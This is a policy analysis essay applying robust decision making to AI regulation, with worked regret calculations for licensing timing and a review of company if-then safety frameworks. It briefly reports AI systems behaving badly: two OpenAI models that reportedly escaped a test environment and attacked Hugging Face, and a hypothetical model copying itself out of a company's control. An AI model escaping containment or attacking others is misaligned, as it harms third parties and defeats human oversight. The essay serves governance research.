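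The results for the third policy depend on how strongly taxes or subsidies change firms' use of machines. Economists can estimate such effects from past automation, and statistical offices already measure growth and inequality. Analysts studying licences for dangerous AI systems have no similar past cases or established measures to use, which probably helps explain why researchers did a quantitative study of an economic question first.

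In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games and works out the players' most likely moves and payoffs, much as Phathanapirom and colleagues did for the government and the utility. When the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and the spread of the technology, rivals may have reasons to cooperate. An RDM analyst would put less weight on the most likely moves and search for the payoffs at which cooperation breaks down.

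### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has also asked people to respond to imagined AI crises, ranging from economic disruption to rogue AI agents. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Rich Girven reported in late 2025 that his RAND team had run 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session on average.

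*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants direct government support. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants work out what the crisis means for American security, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a course to the president.

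The participants had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to speed up American companies. Some also saw a case for giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

Participants disagreed about how aggressively the government should respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured an aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Participants who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

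In RDM terms, the participants disagreed both about a fact (whether the advantage would last) and about the measures of success (how much weight to give national advantage and human survival). Better intelligence could settle only the first disagreement.

The exercises can help planners choose signposts by providing evidence of what officials would want to know in a crisis. But they are weak evidence about which policy would work, because they produce recommendations without showing what would happen if those were followed. The 52 sessions were also spread over nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six runs each. RAND could learn more by changing one fact between otherwise identical runs, such as whether inspectors had confirmed the company's claim, and checking whether the recommendation changed.

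### Planning for early and late arrival

The strategy chapter of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues considers a wider range of futures, though without a model. It begins with a common argument for planning as if AGI will come soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare early and AGI arrives in 2050, they will only have paid for expertise and monitoring sooner than necessary.

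Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and obstruct defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. People can also use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of precaution.

A short calculation shows what the argument for early preparation leaves out. If a measure costs C and would prevent a share e of a loss L, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when the chance of the loss is above

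C / (eL).

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and the possible catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the measure would prevent half the loss, it is worth its cost when the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. If it would prevent only a thousandth of the loss, it would merely break even if the catastrophe were certain. The possible loss is the same in both cases, so its size alone cannot justify a particular rule, and advocates also have to show that the rule would work.

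Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that help whether AGI comes early or late, and they time other policies according to the available evidence.

| Policy area | When to act | Reason | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When tests show a dangerous capability | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it | Officials need access to unreleased systems |
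| Research, talent and computing infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to build, and stopping and restarting is expensive | The money is not available for other uses |
| Jobs and welfare | When employment, wages or productivity change | Officials can measure these effects | Retraining and benefit systems take years to prepare |

They call a policy "timeline-contingent" if it makes sense only under certain assumptions about timing, and give strict near-term safety requirements as an example. Such a policy can still be a good choice. In the earlier invented example, strict rules had the smallest maximum regret even though they were a needless expense if the technology proved harmless.

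Sarma and colleagues also suggest concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late. But they warn against treating the indicators they track as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without dramatic changes in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners cannot fully foresee.

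The warning is reasonable for expensive or permanent measures. For cheap, reversible ones, the history supports the opposite conclusion, since governments may have failed to act on those milestones partly because they had not prepared a response. A trigger that only starts a review also delays the response, and a slow review could use up much of the advance notice.

### Do "no-regret" measures cost little in every future?

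Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, argue that the United States has plans for AI technology but has paid little attention to a comprehensive national strategy. They surveyed existing strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies and identified several "no-regret" steps as foundations. Comparing archetypes can clarify a government's choices, but finding where each strategy fails requires testing it across many futures.

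The investments that Sarma and colleagues recommend under any timeline serve a similar purpose. They recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capabilities, and forums for international coordination. They also recommend that AI companies invest in safety research and that research funders support better forecasting and measurement.

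Taken literally, a measure is no-regret only if

v(with the measure, s) ≥ v(without it, s) in every state s.

Few measures pass this test, because a measure that costs money and has no other use is a loss in any future where nobody needs it. A more practical test is whether the largest possible loss is small.

A government team that can test AI systems comes close to meeting this standard. If AI progress stalls, the government loses some of the money it spent on salaries and computing, and the staff can move to other technical work. The larger danger is that the tests miss something and officials approve a system they would otherwise have delayed. Sarma and colleagues note that a system may score high on a benchmark because it saw the questions during training or practiced one test format. The testing team is therefore a low-regret investment only if officials do not treat a passed test as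 proof of safety.

The team also needs continuing funds to write new tests. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many later models have scored so close together that the test is of little use for comparing them.

The risks of international forums depend on what governments share in them. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sensitive technical information can be used for harm as well as protection, and that rivals have reasons to hide their capabilities. Sharing detailed test results could help a rival or an attacker. Agreeing on emergency contacts and a common way to classify incidents carries much less risk, so governments could start with those.

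Continuous support for computing infrastructure is harder to defend as a no-regret measure. If AI progress stalls, some data centres may stand idle. If AI systems prove hard to control, more computing power could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare. Such support may still be a good investment, but advocates should defend it as a bet that AI will be useful and manageable.

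Even a useful measure may come too late. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some company leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that many preparations would not be ready by then. If a government testing institute takes four years to become useful and a dangerous capability arrives in two, the institute will not be ready to prevent harm. The money lost may be modest, but the regret is large if the government built the institute instead of taking a quicker step, such as borrowing outside experts for six months. A government that takes early arrival seriously needs some measures that work within months.

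### Plans for when prevention fails

Mengesha recommends RDM for governing the most advanced AI systems but does not run a model. Mengesha's main argument is that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would coordinate if prevention failed.

Companies have a weak incentive to fill this gap because they share the benefits of preparation but pay for it individually. Suppose a response plan costs one company 5 and prevents losses of 12, spread equally over six companies. The industry gains 7, but the company that pays recovers only 2 of its 5. Uncertainty about other companies makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments with climate-threshold games in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

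Mengesha therefore proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of possible crises, and an independent panel would set the scenarios. Companies and government agencies would file plans stating which events would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps or conflicts. A company could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power for a good plan. It could forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised. In the example, a company would prefer to carry out its plan if the bond were worth more than 3.

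A small trial would cost little because it would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. Mengesha recognises that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that officials might mistake a full registry for real preparation. The exercises could expose such plans if participants had to show that they have the staff and equipment their plans require.

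The registry would also help modellers, who cannot simulate an AI crisis well without knowing how the main actors would respond. The filed plans would give them initial rules for modelling those responses.

*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (2023) collects strategies that practitioners in many fields use when they have little information and cannot forecast well. Some make a system more robust, and others help it react faster to surprises. The paper suggests that people working on AI risks could use these strategies, but it does not test an AI policy.

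### Proposals for models

A two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, gives a fairly detailed outline of a full study. The second part, *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023), recommends an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and affect one another. The author proposes modelling one problem at a time, such as fairness or existential risk, and sketches possible inputs and measures.

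| Group | Examples from the proposal |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Pace of capability gains, spending on computing power, number of secret AGI laboratories, initial public willingness to resist |
| L: levers | Licences, audits, monitoring of the chip supply chain, chips that save copies of a model, funding for safety research |
| R: relationships | How developers respond to rules, how public opinion changes, how policies affect one another |
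| M: measures | Frequency of harm, compliance costs, fairness, pace of safe development, international cooperation |

An evolutionary algorithm would search for good combinations of levers, and analysts would then test them in tens of thousands of futures. The author advises against building on standard climate-economics models, which assume markets are in equilibrium and people foresee the future perfectly. These assumptions fit poorly with a technology that may change quickly and cause panic.

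The lists are a useful start, but the way analysts sort the items could distort the results. For example, strict licensing might drive some developers into secrecy. A model that sets the number of secret laboratories at random would miss this effect and make strict licensing look safer than it is. Compliance with safety protocols, another suggested measure, can also mislead. If the protocols do not work, a policy could score well on compliance without making anyone safer.

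When a reader asked for real examples, the series' author replied that nobody had yet used decision-making under deep uncertainty for AI governance. Earlier modelling had relied mostly on game theory and standard economics.

A separate 2026 proposal is for a consultancy to build one base model and adapt it for individual think tanks. The futures would include events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with different outcomes for the island's chip factories. The levers would include the think tanks' own plans, such as which officials to approach and which policy to offer them. A think tank would succeed if its plans survived most shocks and it could switch to a prepared alternative within a day of a warning sign.

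This proposal's author still knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance, but saw two dangers in a shared model. Think tanks that relied on it might all make the same mistake, and AI companies might use it to predict what the think tanks would do. Using several independent models would reduce the first danger but cost more.

### Why are there so few quantitative studies?

The lack of an accepted model for AI policy should not by itself prevent a study, since RDM does not require one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using multiple models and involving decision-makers and the public in the analysis. Using multiple models is difficult in AI policy because there are few to compare.

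In the climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature. For each structure, they found the policy with the best expected result across its uncertain parameter values. They then tested these policies across all 100 structures and chose the one with the smallest maximum regret. Accounting for uncertainty about the models in this way favoured faster emissions cuts.

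AI researchers could not easily repeat this exercise. Sarma and colleagues report that few independent models forecast AGI from computing power. The influential ones usually come from a single team or individual, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results. Estimates of some inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, differ by orders of magnitude.

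These models also forecast capabilities, whereas a policy study needs to estimate how a rule would change behaviour. Kolt and colleagues' research on complexity suggests relationships that such a study could include, such as the spread of attacks between similar AI models, but researchers would still have to estimate how often attacks spread this way and how much a rule would reduce that.

Modellers also have little history to check their results against. Robalino and Lempert could check their carbon-tax futures against past economic data, but no comparable record exists for licences on advanced AI, so researchers can rule out few futures this way. They can base estimates on evidence from other regulated industries, but should then vary those estimates widely.

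AI also develops so quickly that a study of today's systems could be out of date before publication if it took as long as the Colorado study, which took about two years. Analysts can reduce this problem by modelling how long a government takes to act relative to how quickly AI capabilities double, and by keeping their model small enough to rerun whenever new evidence arrives.

RDM has developed mainly in fields where planners have more information than they do for AI. RAND uses it for water, energy and coastal resilience, among other areas. Mengesha suggests that a British study using RDM to evaluate state support for nuclear programmes could serve as a template for AI. A first AI study could be much simpler. Even a model with a few inputs would let critics change an assumption and see whether the recommended policy changed, which they cannot do with a strategy paper.

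## How would a staged AI rule fare if dangerous capabilities came early, late or not at all?

An example small enough to work by hand can show which facts determine whether a government should regulate AI now, wait or prepare. All its numbers are illustrative.

A government is considering a licensing regime, under which developers would need permission to train or release their most powerful AI systems. It plans 12 years ahead. A dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, arrives in year 2 (two years from now), in year 6 or never. Each year the capability exists without the regime causes 20 units of harm. Each year of the regime causes 3, mostly by delaying or preventing useful products. Building the regime takes three years.

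The government can choose between three courses:

- **Build now.** Work starts today and the regime is in force from year 3.
- **Wait.** Work starts when the capability arrives and takes three years.
- **Prepare.** The government spends 0.5 a year throughout on groundwork, such as hiring people who can test AI systems and drafting the rules. When the capability arrives, the regime takes only one more year.

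### The costs, step by step

The total cost of a course is

20u + 3r + G,

where u is the number of years in which the capability exists without a regime, r is the number of years the regime is in force, and G is 6 for a government that prepares (12 years at 0.5) and 0 otherwise.

| Course | Arrives in year 2 | Arrives in year 6 | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 20 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 47 | 3 × 9 = 27 | 3 × 9 = 27 |
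| Wait | 20 × 3 + 3 × 7 = 81 | 20 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 69 | 0 |
| Prepare | 20 × 1 + 3 × 9 + 6 = 53 | 20 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 6 = 41 | 6 |

If the capability arrives in year 6, for example, a government that has prepared brings its regime into force in year 7. It goes one year without protection and pays for the groundwork and five years of licensing.

The lowest costs in the three columns are 47, 27 and 0. Subtracting them gives the regrets.

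| Course | Arrives in year 2 | Arrives in year 6 | Never arrives | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Wait | 34 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Prepare | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 |

Preparing is not the cheapest course in any state, but minimax regret selects it because it is never far from the cheapest.

Let q be the chance that the capability arrives at all, and suppose years 2 and 6 are equally likely. The expected costs are then

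- build now: 27 + 10q
- wait: 75q
- prepare: 6 + 41q

Preparing costs less than waiting when q, the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive, is above 6/34 (about 18%), and less than building now when q is below 21/31 (about 68%). The lower limit doesn't depend on how the odds are split between the two dates. The upper limit ranges from 60%, if any arrival would be in year 6, to 78%, if any arrival would be in year 2. Experts who disagree about the date can therefore all support preparing if each puts the chance of arrival between 18% and 60%.

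### How long do AI rules take to build?

Building a licensing regime could plausibly take three years, though that may be optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

| Process | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2021 | August 2026 | About 5 years |
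| EU AI Act, from entry into force to the same power | August 2024 | August 2026 | 2 years |
| New York's RAISE Act, from enactment to effect | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 1 year |
| UK AI Safety Institute, from its start to testing unreleased models | Mid-2023 | Early 2024 | About 8 months |

The European Union's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. *AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) explains that the Council and the Parliament added it later. It also reports that the Commission requested technical standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, but the work was expected to continue into 2026. Companies that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the law, so late standards leave them unsure what to do.

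A law can also take effect before anyone can enforce it. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them for another year, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. When it gained those powers, its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit's parent body, the AI Office, sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, only 27 days after the powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National governments were slower. Only eight member states had reported their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,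 an article on a Chinese news site.

American states have moved faster, with simpler laws. New York enacted its law on 19 December 2025, and *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (Borden Ladner Gervais, 2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require a licence. California's similar law took effect in January 2026. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still advising the state on basic choices, including which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

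If the EU's five years are typical, waiting becomes much worse, with a largest regret of 82. Preparing has a largest regret of 20 and building now has 28 if groundwork still cuts the lead time to one year. If groundwork only halves the five years, those figures become 45.5 for preparing and 21 for building now. A long building time therefore favours preparing over building now only if groundwork removes most of that time.

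*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) uses the dates of the EU's AI Act to simulate the social burden that builds up while institutions lag behind a technology. The law entered into force 1.67 years after ChatGPT's launch, and the simulation then allows two years for rollout. Starting the rollout a year earlier cut the burden by 64%, while shortening it by a year cut the burden by 30%. Rollout is gradual in the simulation, so shortening it by a year brings its midpoint forward by only six months, and the two reductions are almost equal per month of earlier protection. The 1.67-year figure also makes the EU look faster than it was, because the Commission had published its proposal before ChatGPT launched.

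### Does groundwork shorten the wait?

If groundwork doesn't shorten the three-year lead time, preparing is worse than waiting by 6 in every state. The loss is then 87 if the capability comes early, 75 if it comes late and 6 if it never comes. Preparing has a smaller maximum regret than building now only if the regime is in force within about 21 months of the capability's arrival.

Britain's experience with the technical part of the work is encouraging. When Ian Hogarth joined the government in June 2023 to lead what became the AI Safety Institute, his department had one AI researcher. Hogarth (2024) reported in *Third progress report* that after almost eight months the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing advanced systems before release. By May 2024 it had over 30, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the institute, which was renamed the AI Security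 Institute in 2025. A government that started such a body today could probably have it working before year 2.

But Britain had passed no new AI law by then, and the institute has no direct regulatory powers, so its testers can tell ministers that a capability has arrived but cannot make a company apply for a licence. New York needed a year between enacting its law and putting it into effect, even for reporting duties. A one-year lead time for licensing is therefore realistic only if legislators pass the law beforehand and leave officials to activate it.

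The cost of groundwork matters less than its effectiveness. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. If 0.5 in the example stands for that budget, the regime costs about £400 million a year and an unprotected year costs about £2.6 billion. Even if groundwork cost three times as much, the largest regret from preparing would be 26, just below the 27 for building now.

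Groundwork can also decay. The American counterpart received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give it $20 million a year, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Money spent on groundwork in year 1 may therefore do little to speed up the regime's start in year 6, unless somebody tests whether it could still start on time.

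Governments can sometimes act through powers they already have. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the United States used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The testing centre had apparently examined a model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence. If a stopgap like this halved the loss from each unprotected year, from 20 to 10, the largest regret would be 6 for preparing, 14 for waiting and 27 for building now. An effective stopgap weakens the case for building early, though officials who use one without good evidence may block the wrong system.

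### What if the trigger fires at the wrong time?

The example assumes that the government notices the capability on the day it arrives. Each year of delay replaces a year of licensing, which costs 3, with an unprotected year, which costs 20. It therefore adds 17. If the trigger fires d years late, the largest regret of preparing is

14 + 17d.

This reaches 27, the largest regret of building now, when d is 13/17 of a year, or about nine months. If the trigger is later than that, building now is the minimax regret choice. Nine months is a small margin for such a fast-moving technology. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

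A government that reviews the evidence once a year could miss the limit because of its review schedule alone. A capability that appears just after one review may go unnoticed for almost 12 months. If a capability is equally likely to appear at any time between reviews, the delay exceeds nine months about a quarter of the time. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities emerged in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

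Reporting rules can help. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Every three months, large developers must also send summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York allows 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These periods are all well under nine months, but the time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it. A capability that nobody has tested for, or that causes no incident, can remain hidden for longer.

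In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post. A regulator that relies on voluntary announcements cannot count on meeting the nine-month limit, whether or not today's rules contain usable triggers.

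A trigger can also fire when no dangerous capability exists. If a government that has prepared reacts to a false alarm in year 2, its regime runs from year 3 to year 12 and the total cost is 33, compared with 27 for building now. In the harmless state, preparing costs more than building now if a false alarm comes before year 4, unless the government can withdraw the regime once it discovers the mistake.

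### Could the government build now and repeal later?

Suppose the government builds now but can repeal the regime in year 6 if the capability has not arrived. In the harmless state, it pays for three years of licensing instead of nine, for a total cost of 9. Its costs when the capability arrives are unchanged, so its largest regret falls from 27 to 9, less than the largest regret of 14 for preparing.

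For a fair comparison, the prepared government must also be able to stop its groundwork in year 6. This lowers its cost by 3 in the harmless state, but its largest regret is still 14, from arrival in year 6. If arrival is equally likely in years 2 and 6, building now has the lowest expected cost once the chance of arrival is above about 38%. The option to repeal therefore reverses the original result under minimax regret, and also under expected cost for many plausible odds.

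However, the government must be able to use that option. If its successors fail to repeal the regime, the cost in the harmless state is again 27. The expected cost in that state is below 14 only if repeal is at least 72% likely.

The EU has shown that legislators can loosen an AI law. Its rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but a package of amendments moved them to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the same package added bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now includes both changes. This is only partial evidence that AI rules are easy to repeal, because the EU postponed duties that had not yet begun.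 Ending rules already in force may be harder, because staff work on them and companies that have paid to comply may welcome the burden on new competitors. Ziosi and colleagues see a risk that governments acting too early will entrench ineffective policies.

Repeal also requires knowing that the danger has passed. In the example, a capability that has not arrived by year 6 never will, but a real government could not be sure of that. If the capability arrived in year 9, a government that had repealed its regime would spend the last three years rebuilding it, at a total cost of 9 + 60 = 69, compared with 27 if it had kept the regime. Its regret would be 42, as large as the worst regret from waiting.

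The government can avoid most of this loss by returning to groundwork in year 6 instead of abolishing everything. It would then pay 12 if the capability never arrived and 38 if it arrived in year 9. Its largest regret would be 12, still slightly below the 14 for preparing.

### Evasion, rivals and growing costs

Some developers may evade the regime or move abroad, and foreign rivals may never be subject to it. If licensing prevents only half the harm, each year after the capability arrives costs 10 even with the regime in force. The largest regrets become 27 for building now, 14 for waiting and 6 for preparing, the same as with the stopgap. But the total costs are much higher, because no course on the list can prevent most of the damage. If the capability arrives in year 2, building now costs 137 and preparing costs 143. The example also treats the arrival date as fixed, although strict rules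 in one country might slow its own developers or encourage rivals to speed up.

The cost of licensing may also grow each year, because delaying a medicine or research tool delays whatever people would have built with it. If the regime costs 3 in its first year and 20% more each year, nine years cost about 62 instead of 27. The largest regret is then about 62 for building now, 23 for waiting and 6 for preparing. But if licensing costs less than 2 a year, the largest regret is smaller for building now than for preparing. Advocates of early rules therefore have good reason to keep the first version light, provided it still prevents the harm.

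### What if the loss cannot be repaired?

The figure of 20 a year could describe steady damage, such as fraud, or a 2% annual chance of a disaster that costs 1,000. Both have the same expected cost, but they differ under minimax regret, which includes the case in which the disaster happens. If dangerous capabilities arrive in year 6 and the disaster strikes during the unprotected year that follows, a government that prepared has a regret of 994, because building now would have avoided the disaster.

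Let L be the loss from each unprotected year. When L is above 33, preparing has a larger worst-case regret than building now. Building now also has a lower expected cost than preparing when the chance of arrival exceeds 42/(L + 42), a threshold that falls as L rises.

| Loss per unprotected year | Chance of arrival above which building now is cheaper than preparing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 68% |
| 100 | 30% |
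| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

As L grows without limit, the required chance falls towards zero. This seems to favour building now, but the same reasoning also supports far more drastic measures. Building now still leaves a year without protection if the capability arrives in year 2. An immediate halt to AI development that closed this gap would be justified whatever finite loss it caused, however unlikely the danger. If L is literally infinite, the calculation cannot rank the original courses, because each leaves some chance of an unprotected year and so has an infinite expected loss.

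Officials can avoid this by reporting unprotected time separately from money. If dangerous capabilities have a 10% chance of arriving, split equally between years 2 and 6, building now leaves an average of 0.05 unprotected years and preparing leaves 0.1. Building now costs 18.9 more on average, not counting the harm itself. The government would therefore pay 378 for each unprotected year it avoided, or 126 times the annual cost of licensing. Officials who cannot put a price on catastrophe can still decide whether to pay that much, and can compare it with the cost of getting the same reduction from a faster trigger or better groundwork.

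## Do today's AI rules have triggers that work?

Several AI companies and a few governments have staged rules for advanced AI. For such a rule to work, people must be able to measure its indicator, the trigger must fire early enough, the response must be ready, and somebody must carry it out. Companies have written more detailed triggers than governments have, but companies can also rewrite theirs. Governments can enforce their laws, but most of the legal duties stay the same however AI develops.

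### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model gains a particular dangerous ability, the developer will hold it back until particular safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can still agree on the promise, much as a coastal city can agree to act at a set sea level. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds.

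The frameworks now differ mainly in what a threshold requires the company to do. The table includes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Framework | Triggers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
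| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and loss of control, with earlier alert thresholds | A response plan after an alert, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, the ability to commit sabotage, and automated research | Safeguards and published risk reports, with a duty to delay only in limited circumstances |

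Mengesha credits these policies with clear internal triggers but points out that each covers only one type of hazard at a time. For example, a model that copied itself out of a company's control but could not improve itself might not set off any planned response. The policies also allow exceptions. OpenAI's lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

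### What did Anthropic change about pausing?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the older policy included a promise to pause. Some outsiders regarded this promise as binding, partly because employees had told them it was.

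Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. Its duty to delay now depends on what competitors do and applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

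| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Yes, until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A careless competitor is close behind, or the evidence is unclear | No |

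Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much influence the careful developer has. In an invented example, Anthropic's models add 1 unit of risk a year. Its rivals add 4 if Anthropic pauses, but 3 if it continues, because its research and example make them safer. The total is 4 either way, so Anthropic would need more influence than this to justify continuing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that a leading company also accelerates the field. If Anthropic's presence led its rivals to add another half unit, continuing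 would raise the total to 4.5, and pausing would be better.

Anthropic also had trouble measuring its old thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In the new policy, the company also drops fixed lists of future safeguards, which it had found too rigid, and asks developers to argue that their systems are safe.

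*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitments among the decisions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's AI law and its delay of the Mythos model. These decisions cost the company money and are good evidence about its present managers. But a commitment is most useful when competition gives managers a reason to break it, and the new policy removes the duty to delay when a rival is close and careless.

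Anthropic's reasoning justifies doubts about an open-ended promise to pause on its own, but not the lack of any firm promise when the evidence about rivals is unclear. The company could have promised to pause for a few weeks in such cases, which would have given up only part of its lead and allowed it time to find out more. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that is not a commitment outsiders can hold it to.

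### Can anyone tell when the research threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible.

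Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, because the second ninefold increase multiplies the first.

Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if progress stays at its old pace, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Suppose people's contribution to progress falls from 1 to 0.5 while AI's rises from 0 to 0.5. AI then does half the work, but the overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is sensible for a rule about runaway progress, but a regulator worried about people losing track of AI research would need another indicator.

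Even with a fixed definition, people could dispute whether the threshold had been crossed. METR estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the threshold of twice that rate was well within the estimate's margin of error. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had probably been crossed, according to thezvi.

On 9 November the company wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

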